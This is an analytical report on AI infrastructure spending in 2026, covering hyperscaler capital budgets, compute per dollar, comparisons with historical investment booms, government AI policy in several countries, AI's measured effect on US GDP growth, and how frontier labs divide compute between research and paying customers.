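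The increases in spending forecasts during 2026 are a weaker sign of expansion than the growth in spending since 2024. Amazon's increase probably added little capacity. Alphabet's July increase mainly reflected earlier deliveries, which add computing power in 2026 but may reduce the amount added in later years.

Higher prices also weaken any feedback from one round of spending to the next. Data centres compete with PC makers for memory chips, and when the supply can't grow quickly, part of each extra dollar just raises prices for everyone. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in the third quarter, and Nadella attributed weak demand for PCs to high prices caused by the memory shortage. Spending can keep growing for a while even if the buildout doesn't, because a hyperscaler that increases its budget by 13% when prices have also risen by 13% buys no more capacity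 than before.

### From dollars to computing power

So far computing power has grown faster than spending. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The four companies' spending rose 1.84-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that a dollar bought about 36% more computing power than a year earlier, despite higher memory prices. The comparison is imperfect because many other companies buy chips too and the four also spend on buildings. But the gap is wide enough that better chips have probably more than offset higher prices.

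Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are also more powerful. That is about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of everything sold so far. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 12 million would have been sold that year. Another 30 million would be sold in 2026, bringing the total to 50 million. At this rate, most of the world's AI computing power is always less than a year old, so a company that stopped buying chips for a year would end up with a much smaller share of it.

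H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed, but running a model also depends on how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory. The measure may therefore understate growth in the amount of AI people can use. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Deployment can therefore grow faster than spending or peak computing power.

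At $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre capacity, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would pay for about 15 gigawatts, and TrendForce's nine-company total would pay for about 19. Both figures are upper limits, because some of the money goes on warehouses, ordinary servers and replacements for old equipment. If a gigawatt cost 10% more, the four companies could afford about 1.3 gigawatts less.

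Some of the 2026 budget won't add capacity until 2027 or later, because companies pay for sites long before they open. Figures for equipment going into service are better evidence of the capacity users have now. Microsoft added 24 data centres in the third quarter. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year.

### Compared with railways and telecoms

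A fairer way to compare today's spending with earlier booms is to measure each industry's capital spending in a single year as a share of its home country's GDP. Comparing dollar amounts is misleading because economies have grown and prices have risen.

The four companies' spending was about 0.9% of American GDP in 2024 and will be about 2.3% in 2026, with GDP at roughly $32 trillion. American telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000, by common estimates, and British railway investment at around 7% of British GDP in 1847. Relative to GDP, the AI buildout is about twice as large as the telecoms boom and a third as large as the railway boom. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would be about 3% of GDP. Matching the railway boom would take more than $2 trillion a year.

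The 2.3% figure overstates how much of the American economy goes into AI through Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, because they build data centres all over the world and their totals include purchases unrelated to AI. But it leaves out Oracle and many smaller builders. TrendForce's nine companies will spend about 0.8% of world GDP in 2026, which is perhaps the better figure for a global industry.

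Chips wear out much sooner than railway lines, so AI companies that want to keep their current capacity can't cut spending as sharply as railway companies did once the main lines were finished. If other companies split their spending as Alphabet does, about two thirds of the money spent on AI in 2026 will go on equipment due for replacement by 2032, although cheaper and more efficient chips would reduce the cost of replacing it.

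### What goes directly to deployment

Besides computing power, an organisation that adopts AI has to pay for software, for connecting it to its own systems and for teaching staff to use it. These costs are much harder to add up than the capital spending of four companies, because they are spread across a huge number of businesses, which usually record them as ordinary expenses such as software, consulting and wages.

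Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had 30 million paid seats in the June quarter of 2026, up from 20 million the quarter before, according to Herrera. Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses at $30 a month per person. At that price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 6% of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. Actual revenue could be lower because of discounts, or higher because some customers also pay based on usage. The number of these customers grew by more than 75% in the September quarter.

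The accounts of the cloud businesses include far more of what companies pay for AI. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter, while their parent companies spent $175 billion on capital assets. Much of that revenue comes from sources unrelated to adopting AI, such as ordinary storage and the rent that labs pay to train models. It also includes sales of TPUs, and TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reports that these contributed significantly to Google Cloud's growth. But the revenue excludes what businesses pay directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

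Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier. Amazon didn't disclose the dollar amount, so the growth could be from a small base.

Staff time may cost more than the software. Suppose each of the 30 million Copilot users spends two working days a year learning to use it, at a cost to their employer of $300 a day. The training would cost $18 billion a year, compared with $10.8 billion for the licences, and employers would record almost all of it as wages. Licences and training together would still equal only about a sixth of Microsoft's capital spending.

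## Government money and policy for building and using AI

Governments spend far less on AI than companies do. The largest American request for AI computing, $46 billion in the 2027 budget, equals about 6% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Congress had not approved the request by early December. Governments have more influence through taxes, permits, export licences and orders to their own agencies than through spending.

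Governments spend public money on AI in several ways. They give grants for research or buildings without expecting repayment, and they buy chips and software for their own use. They also give companies tax relief and take equity stakes in them, hoping for a profit. Politicians also present private investment as their own achievement. In January 2025, at the White House, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were to provide the initial money, with none coming from the federal budget.

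The measures also have different aims. Some are meant to build capacity, others to speed up the use of AI or to slow down a rival.

| Measure | Form | Size | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Pentagon AI infrastructure | Procurement | $46 billion requested | Building capacity |
| US: Genesis Mission | Grants and research facilities | $5 billion pledged | Speeding use, in science |
| US: immediate write-offs for equipment | Tax relief | No fixed limit | Building capacity |
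| US: faster permits and federal land | Regulation | Little public money | Building capacity |
| US: adoption orders of June 2026 | Instructions to agencies | No dedicated money | Speeding use |
| US: rule on remote access to chips | Export licences | Little public money | Slowing a rival |
| China: third national chip fund | State equity | 344 billion yuan | Building capacity |
| China: AI Plus | Adoption targets | 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Speeding use |
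| EU: gigafactories | Grants and private investment | €20 billion planned | Building capacity |
| Abu Dhabi: MGX | State equity | Stakes in labs and data centres | Building capacity |

### The American budget

The Pentagon put its largest AI projects for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, in a $350 billion package outside its regular budget. It wanted Congress to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for expanding drone production. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) lists $29.5 billion for secure data centres and AI supercomputers, so the $46 billion may include other infrastructure.

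According to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for a group that coordinates autonomous weapons, up from $225 million a year earlier, because the wars in Ukraine and Iran have both involved thousands of cheap drones. These wars explain the request at least as well as competition with China does.

Such requests are poor evidence of what the United States spends. Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion more for the autonomous weapons group. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not settled either the regular defence budget or the extra package. It also reported that Democrats, who take control in January, had promised close oversight of Pentagon contracts and investments. Rainey (2026),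 in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, called the full request a long shot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still pressing for it on December 5, less than a week before federal funding was due to expire, according to *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026).

The Trump administration has been quicker to order AI adoption than to fund it. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to adopt AI rapidly, and three days later a presidential memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up too. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, pointed out that the $87.6 billion emergency budget request that followed contained no dedicated money for the software these orders call for. The military mostly buys such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance,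 and the Iran war had drained them. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from a dedicated budget. Still, a commander who has to cancel flight hours to buy software has a good reason to adopt it slowly, despite the orders.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to bring AI into government-backed science, initially without a defined budget. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams applying AI to problems in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion for AI in science. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), this money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA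 and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

The administration has proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 55%, or $4.8 billion, almost as much as the Genesis pledge. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House official, told Liu that the NSF funded much of the early research that led to modern AI. The same budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories (Buntz 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). If Congress approved all of this, the government would be moving research money into AI more than increasing the total. But Congress may well refuse, as it rejected a 57% cut to the NSF the year before (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*).

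The government's ordinary purchases are also small compared with the buildout. The White House has requested $75.7 billion for all of civilian agencies' information technology in 2027, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Amazon spent more than that on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and most of the agencies' technology isn't AI.

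### Tax relief, land and permits

The federal government probably gives more money to the AI buildout through tax breaks than through grants. A law Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. Under the ordinary schedule for computers, they would spread the deduction over six tax years.

Suppose a company buys $100 of servers and pays federal tax at 21%. Deducting the whole cost at once saves it $21 in tax that year. Under the ordinary depreciation schedule, it would deduct $20 in the first year and save $4.20. Immediate deduction therefore leaves it with $16.80 more cash that year, which it pays back through higher taxes over the next five years. If its cost of capital is 8% a year, paying the tax later is worth about $2.60, much like a 2.6% discount on the servers.

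The economist Jason Furman puts the American buildout at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. If three quarters of that is equipment, the rule could give companies $106 billion more cash in the first year and a lasting benefit of about $16 billion, which is over three times the Genesis pledge. Both figures are upper limits, since some companies have too little taxable profit to use the whole deduction. The rule also subsidises equipment unrelated to AI.

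Immediate deductions also help each round of spending fund the next. A company that buys more servers every year postpones more tax each year than it owes from earlier postponements, so it has extra cash for as long as its spending grows. When spending stops growing, this advantage shrinks and the postponed taxes start to come due. A 2.6% discount is too small to drive a boom, but the extra cash matters more to companies whose free cash flow has turned negative.

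The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, lists more than 90 policy actions to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. It has no budget, although a Pentagon official cited it to support the 2027 request for supercomputers. On the day the plan appeared, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Private developers are supposed to pay for the data centres, so the government mainly contributes land and faster permits.

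The United States has also used state equity. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel that money under earlier programmes, so adding the stake to the original awards would count the same money twice.

### China, the European Union and Abu Dhabi

China relies more heavily on state equity. The third phase of its national chip fund, which began in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. Spread over five years, that would be less than $10 billion a year. In January 2025 the chip fund helped set up a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI. Two months later officials announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies, which they expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors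 over 20 years. That would average about $7 billion a year, including the private money.

These funds do not include local support. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidy offsets the cost of the extra power these chips need to do the same work as Nvidia's.

China also has targets for AI adoption. In August 2025, the State Council published the AI Plus plan, which aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

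The plan doesn't define the penetration rate precisely, which makes the targets hard to test. If nine out of ten new phones contain an AI assistant, an official could report success even if no factory had changed how it works. Local officials who want promotion have an incentive to count generously. The targets can get people to try AI sooner, but meeting them is weak evidence that people keep using it or that it helps them. The targets also go further than the American orders of June 2026, which apply to government agencies and not to the whole economy.

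The European Union's main project is a group of AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that. The Commission set aside €20 billion of the total for up to five gigafactories, and that figure also depends on private partners. Under its financing proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the host countries would have to contribute at least as much. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU would pay at most €680 million, and if the host countries only matched that, private investors would have to provide about €2.6 billion.

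Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total. At the rate Andy Jassy described in October 2026, Amazon installs that many in 12 weeks. The chips may differ in power, but the programme is too small to match the American companies. It makes more sense as a way to give European researchers and firms some computing power they don't have to rent from abroad.

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the United Arab Emirates, has much more capital to invest relative to its size. Its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and in October 2025 it joined a group that agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. When a lab spends MGX's money on computing power, the same dollars appear in the lab's costs, its supplier's revenue and perhaps the supplier's capital spending. Adding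 sovereign investment to company spending would therefore overstate the buildout.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments also announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $250 billion. It needs American chips, so Washington can influence how fast it grows. In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Abu Dhabi wants both a profit and an industry that can replace oil, so it may accept lower returns than a private investor would.

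### Does rivalry with China drive American policy?

American officials often describe AI as a race with China that only one country can win. Trump said in September 2026 that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In April, Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, called China the pace-setter. In December, Hegseth asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Gil and Hegseth were both arguing for more money, which officials have long justified by citing foreign threats.

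*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how an AI race between countries could escalate. In its model, a country's AI strength depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When a rival gains strength, the country can increase its own supply of these or reduce the rival's. The rival has the same choices, so each side's response can provoke another. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power. The model isn't based on data yet, so it can't show that such a race is happening.

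Export controls are the best evidence that the United States is trying to hold China back. Since 2022 it has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not add any infrastructure in America, and it may reduce American companies' sales.

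Slowing a rival through export controls costs the government itself little. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, $414.2 million for all its work in 2027. That is less than a tenth of the Genesis pledge.

Trump has not always put the AI race with China first. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was more powerful than any AI chip Nvidia could sell there at the time. Supporters argued, however, that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China was also willing to give up some computing power to help its own chip makers. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies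 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

The United States has asked its AI companies for safeguards but has not asked them to build more slowly. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including any tendency to hack other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the process.

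The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding but said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't limit how much compute a company can build or how soon it can release a model. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the safeguards law later.

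Trump's statements have shifted back and forth. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and two weeks later he signed the Accord. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has become more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but he still opposes binding limits on American developers.

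The Pentagon has labelled certain domestic AI firms as supply-chain risks, The Cipher Brief reported, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Competition with China alone doesn't explain this, since a government concerned only with winning would want all its leading labs to succeed. The US government also wanted control over how the military could use their models.

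Rivalry therefore explains the export controls well and partly explains the defence requests. It explains the proposed cuts to basic science and the sale of H200 chips much less well. It does not explain the write-offs, which business groups had wanted for all kinds of equipment long before ChatGPT.

### The buildout's effect on economic growth

Politicians also have an economic reason to support the buildout. During 2026, people commonly claimed that AI spending was keeping the American economy afloat. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, Trump and his advisers cited figures on AI's economic contribution as proof that regulation must not get in the way. The newspaper found estimates that AI had produced 92% or 39% of American growth in 2025, and others as low as zero.

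The disagreement is mostly about imports. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If a company builds a $100 million data centre in Virginia and fills it with $75 million of foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians subtract $75 million for the imports, so GDP rises by only $25 million. Estimates that count the investment without subtracting the imports make the contribution look four times as large.

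Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) credited growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to the AI boom, with investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4%. After the government revised growth up to 4.3%, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips and found that the two roughly cancelled out. Russian analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026) calculated that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off growth. That subtraction only removes foreign goods already counted in the investment figure, so it doesn't mean that AI equipment held the economy back.

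Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom had raised GDP. He first took spending on data centres and equipment above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. In the simulation, this spending raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. The simulation leaves out productivity gains, but this probably matters little so far, because Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on national productivity still appeared small.

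Furman's 0.3% is the total effect since mid-2024, not an addition to growth every year. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimated that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and would add about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Over the two years, that is about twice Furman's figure. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put AI's contribution to recent growth much higher, at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If imports make up 75% of data centre spending, that spending would have to rise by 5.2% of GDP in a year to add 1.3 points, which is twice the size of the entire buildout. Slok's estimate must therefore either not subtract imports or cover much more than data centres.

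If the lower estimates are right, a slower buildout would reduce economic growth only modestly. Capital Economics expects a 10% annual fall in AI spending to take about 0.1% off GDP growth. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, with no recession. He warns that this is only one model.

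A slower AI buildout would also help some other parts of the economy. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. With the economy near full employment, extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates, which discourages homebuilding. Carollo and colleagues found that AI had raised the prices of memory chips and software enough to add to inflation. A pause would ease the pressure on interest rates and prices, though perhaps too slowly for the politicians who ordered it to get credit.

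The stock market gives politicians a stronger reason to hesitate. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. If investors expect tighter rules, shares can fall in a day, long before anyone cancels a data centre, and voters with retirement savings would notice. Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, told CBS News that the economy was "leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich".

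Officials use growth as an argument against regulation, but it's harder to show that they would regulate more if the economy depended less on AI. Trump also opposes strict rules for other reasons, including China. The remote-access rule suggests that economic dependence doesn't rule out every restraint, since he was willing to risk some American companies' sales to slow China down. A binding limit on American developers would be a harder test, because it could hurt share prices and, in his view, also help China.

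## Whether the computing power serves customers or builds new models

Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and up to 7% went to free access to Claude. The split is good evidence of what a frontier lab wants compute for, because at the same time Anthropic was telling investors that customers wanted more than it could supply.

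The calculation starts with Anthropic's cost of revenue, the $2.38 billion it spent to deliver what it sold. Most of that went to running Claude for customers, but cost of revenue can also include payment fees and customer support. Tom's Hardware counted all of it as compute, so its figure for paying customers is an upper limit. It then estimated that free access cost no more than $640 million. Subtracting both amounts from the total leaves at least $5.93 billion for everything else.

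A year earlier, paying customers' share had been as high as 44%. Anthropic's compute bill grew by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. By these estimates, about $4.7 billion of the increase went to research and internal use and $1.4 billion to paying customers. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving those customers rose only 2.3-fold, so that cost fell from 88 cents to about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

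Anthropic could have given customers more computing power. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reported that Anthropic assigns its shared pool of chips to whatever work is most productive. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company had spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips and clouds. Anthropic kept two thirds of the pool for itself while customers waited, which supports the claim that it buys compute to get better AI sooner. But some research also helps existing customers. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly because it was more efficient, and a more efficient model lets the same chips serve more people.

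The accounts don't separate training from experiments or internal use. Internal use may be large, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The accounts put an employee's use of Claude to fix the billing system in the same category as a researcher's test of a new training method. They also measure spending, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute.

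In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute cost about $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of this was for capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic rents this way when demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered, so the share of computing power serving customers may have risen. But the rented chips could equally have let researchers keep using the cheaper chips under long contracts.

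### OpenAI and the smaller labs

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, according to accounts that Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot reported. If all of that money had gone to compute, research would have accounted for 72% of compute spending. But research and development also includes wages and data, and $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of cost of revenue, or roughly $6.1 billion, also went to Microsoft. Counting only the payments to Microsoft lowers research's share to 64%.

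Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a still lower figure. It cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and estimates that about half was for research. The $16.3 billion counts payments to Microsoft, which may have covered more than compute, and leaves out suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Free users add further uncertainty, since only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay. If OpenAI doesn't include the cost of serving the others in its cost of revenue, that figure greatly understates how much compute the public uses.

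Smaller labs devote even more of their compute to research. Epoch AI compared spending on research and inference at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The table compares them with OpenAI and Anthropic. The full-year 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports that predate the prospectus.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for users | Research share |
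|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

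A lab has to pay for research before it has customers, which explains the high research shares at MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's share fell as it grew, as one might expect, but Anthropic's seems to have risen even though its revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's. Having few customers therefore doesn't fully explain a large research share.

### Most research compute doesn't train a released model

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs that produce new models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

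Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations and its chips run at a quarter of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $6.7 million. Denain and Wu added up the training costs for all the models a company had released. They compared the total with the company's research compute spending over a period one quarter earlier than the release period, because companies pay for research before they release the models.

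The results are uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because researchers wait for results and fix failed jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

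If the same range of 10% to 23% applied to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, its final training runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, at most 15% of its compute bill. A lab uses most of its research compute to learn what works. Extra compute can let it finish the next model sooner because researchers can test more ideas at once, even if the final run takes as long as before.

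### The labs' share of the world's compute

Frontier labs account for only part of the buildout. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Its estimates for the five labs with the most compute add up to 6.1 million.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
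|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

That is about 38% of the 16 million. With the slower installation time, the labs' share would be about half, or somewhat less, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running.

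The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its electrical capacity, and an independent calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same figure. The Anthropic estimate comes mainly from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. But OpenAI also had a reason to misstate Anthropic's capacity.

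Google's computing power is even harder to categorize, because it is split roughly equally between Google Cloud and the rest of the company, and DeepMind's work uses both halves. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer products built on its model, Gemini, along with search, advertising and maps. Google's finance chief expected Google Cloud to get just over half in 2026. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind's share would be about 1.6 million.

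When Anthropic trains a model on chips it rents from Google Cloud, Google is serving a customer and Anthropic is building a new model with the same chips. Google's two halves therefore do not correspond to customers and research.

At Meta, generative AI competes for chips mainly with recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Recommenders use large neural networks, some of which Meta trains on thousands of chips. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, including recommenders, rather than generative AI. Later that year it hired heavily for its new frontier lab and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the lab had between 33% and 81% of Meta's working AI chips by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 52%.

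Recommenders are a form of deployment, and billions of people use them. But they aren't part of a rush towards more capable AI, since Meta was using them to sell advertisements long before ChatGPT. Their profits do help pay for Meta's frontier research.

Microsoft's January 2026 rule for scarce chips puts its researchers ahead of Azure customers, but this is weaker evidence that the buildout is for developing new models than it may seem. Microsoft's own products, including the Copilot assistants for office work and programming, come before research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Some Azure customers are also AI labs. If Microsoft keeps chips for Copilot that OpenAI would have used for experiments, the rule moves computing power away from research.

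### An estimate for frontier research

A simple calculation combines the labs' share of the world's compute with the share they devote to research. If the five labs use half of the world's AI compute and two thirds of that goes to research, frontier research takes one third of the total:

½ × ⅔ = ⅓

The labs' share is plausibly half at most. Epoch AI's central estimates put it at 38%, which lowers the answer to a quarter. Counting all chips sold, including those not yet installed, puts it at about 30% and lowers the answer to a fifth.

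The two-thirds figure comes from Anthropic in 2026, and applying it to all five labs at the end of 2025 is generous. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and Anthropic about 60%. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research, which would be 63% of its total. Across these three labs, research used about 58% of compute. Meta and SpaceXAI had fewer paying users for their models, so their research shares were probably higher.

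| Labs' share of world compute | Half for research | Two thirds for research | Three quarters for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 38% | 19% | 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 38% |

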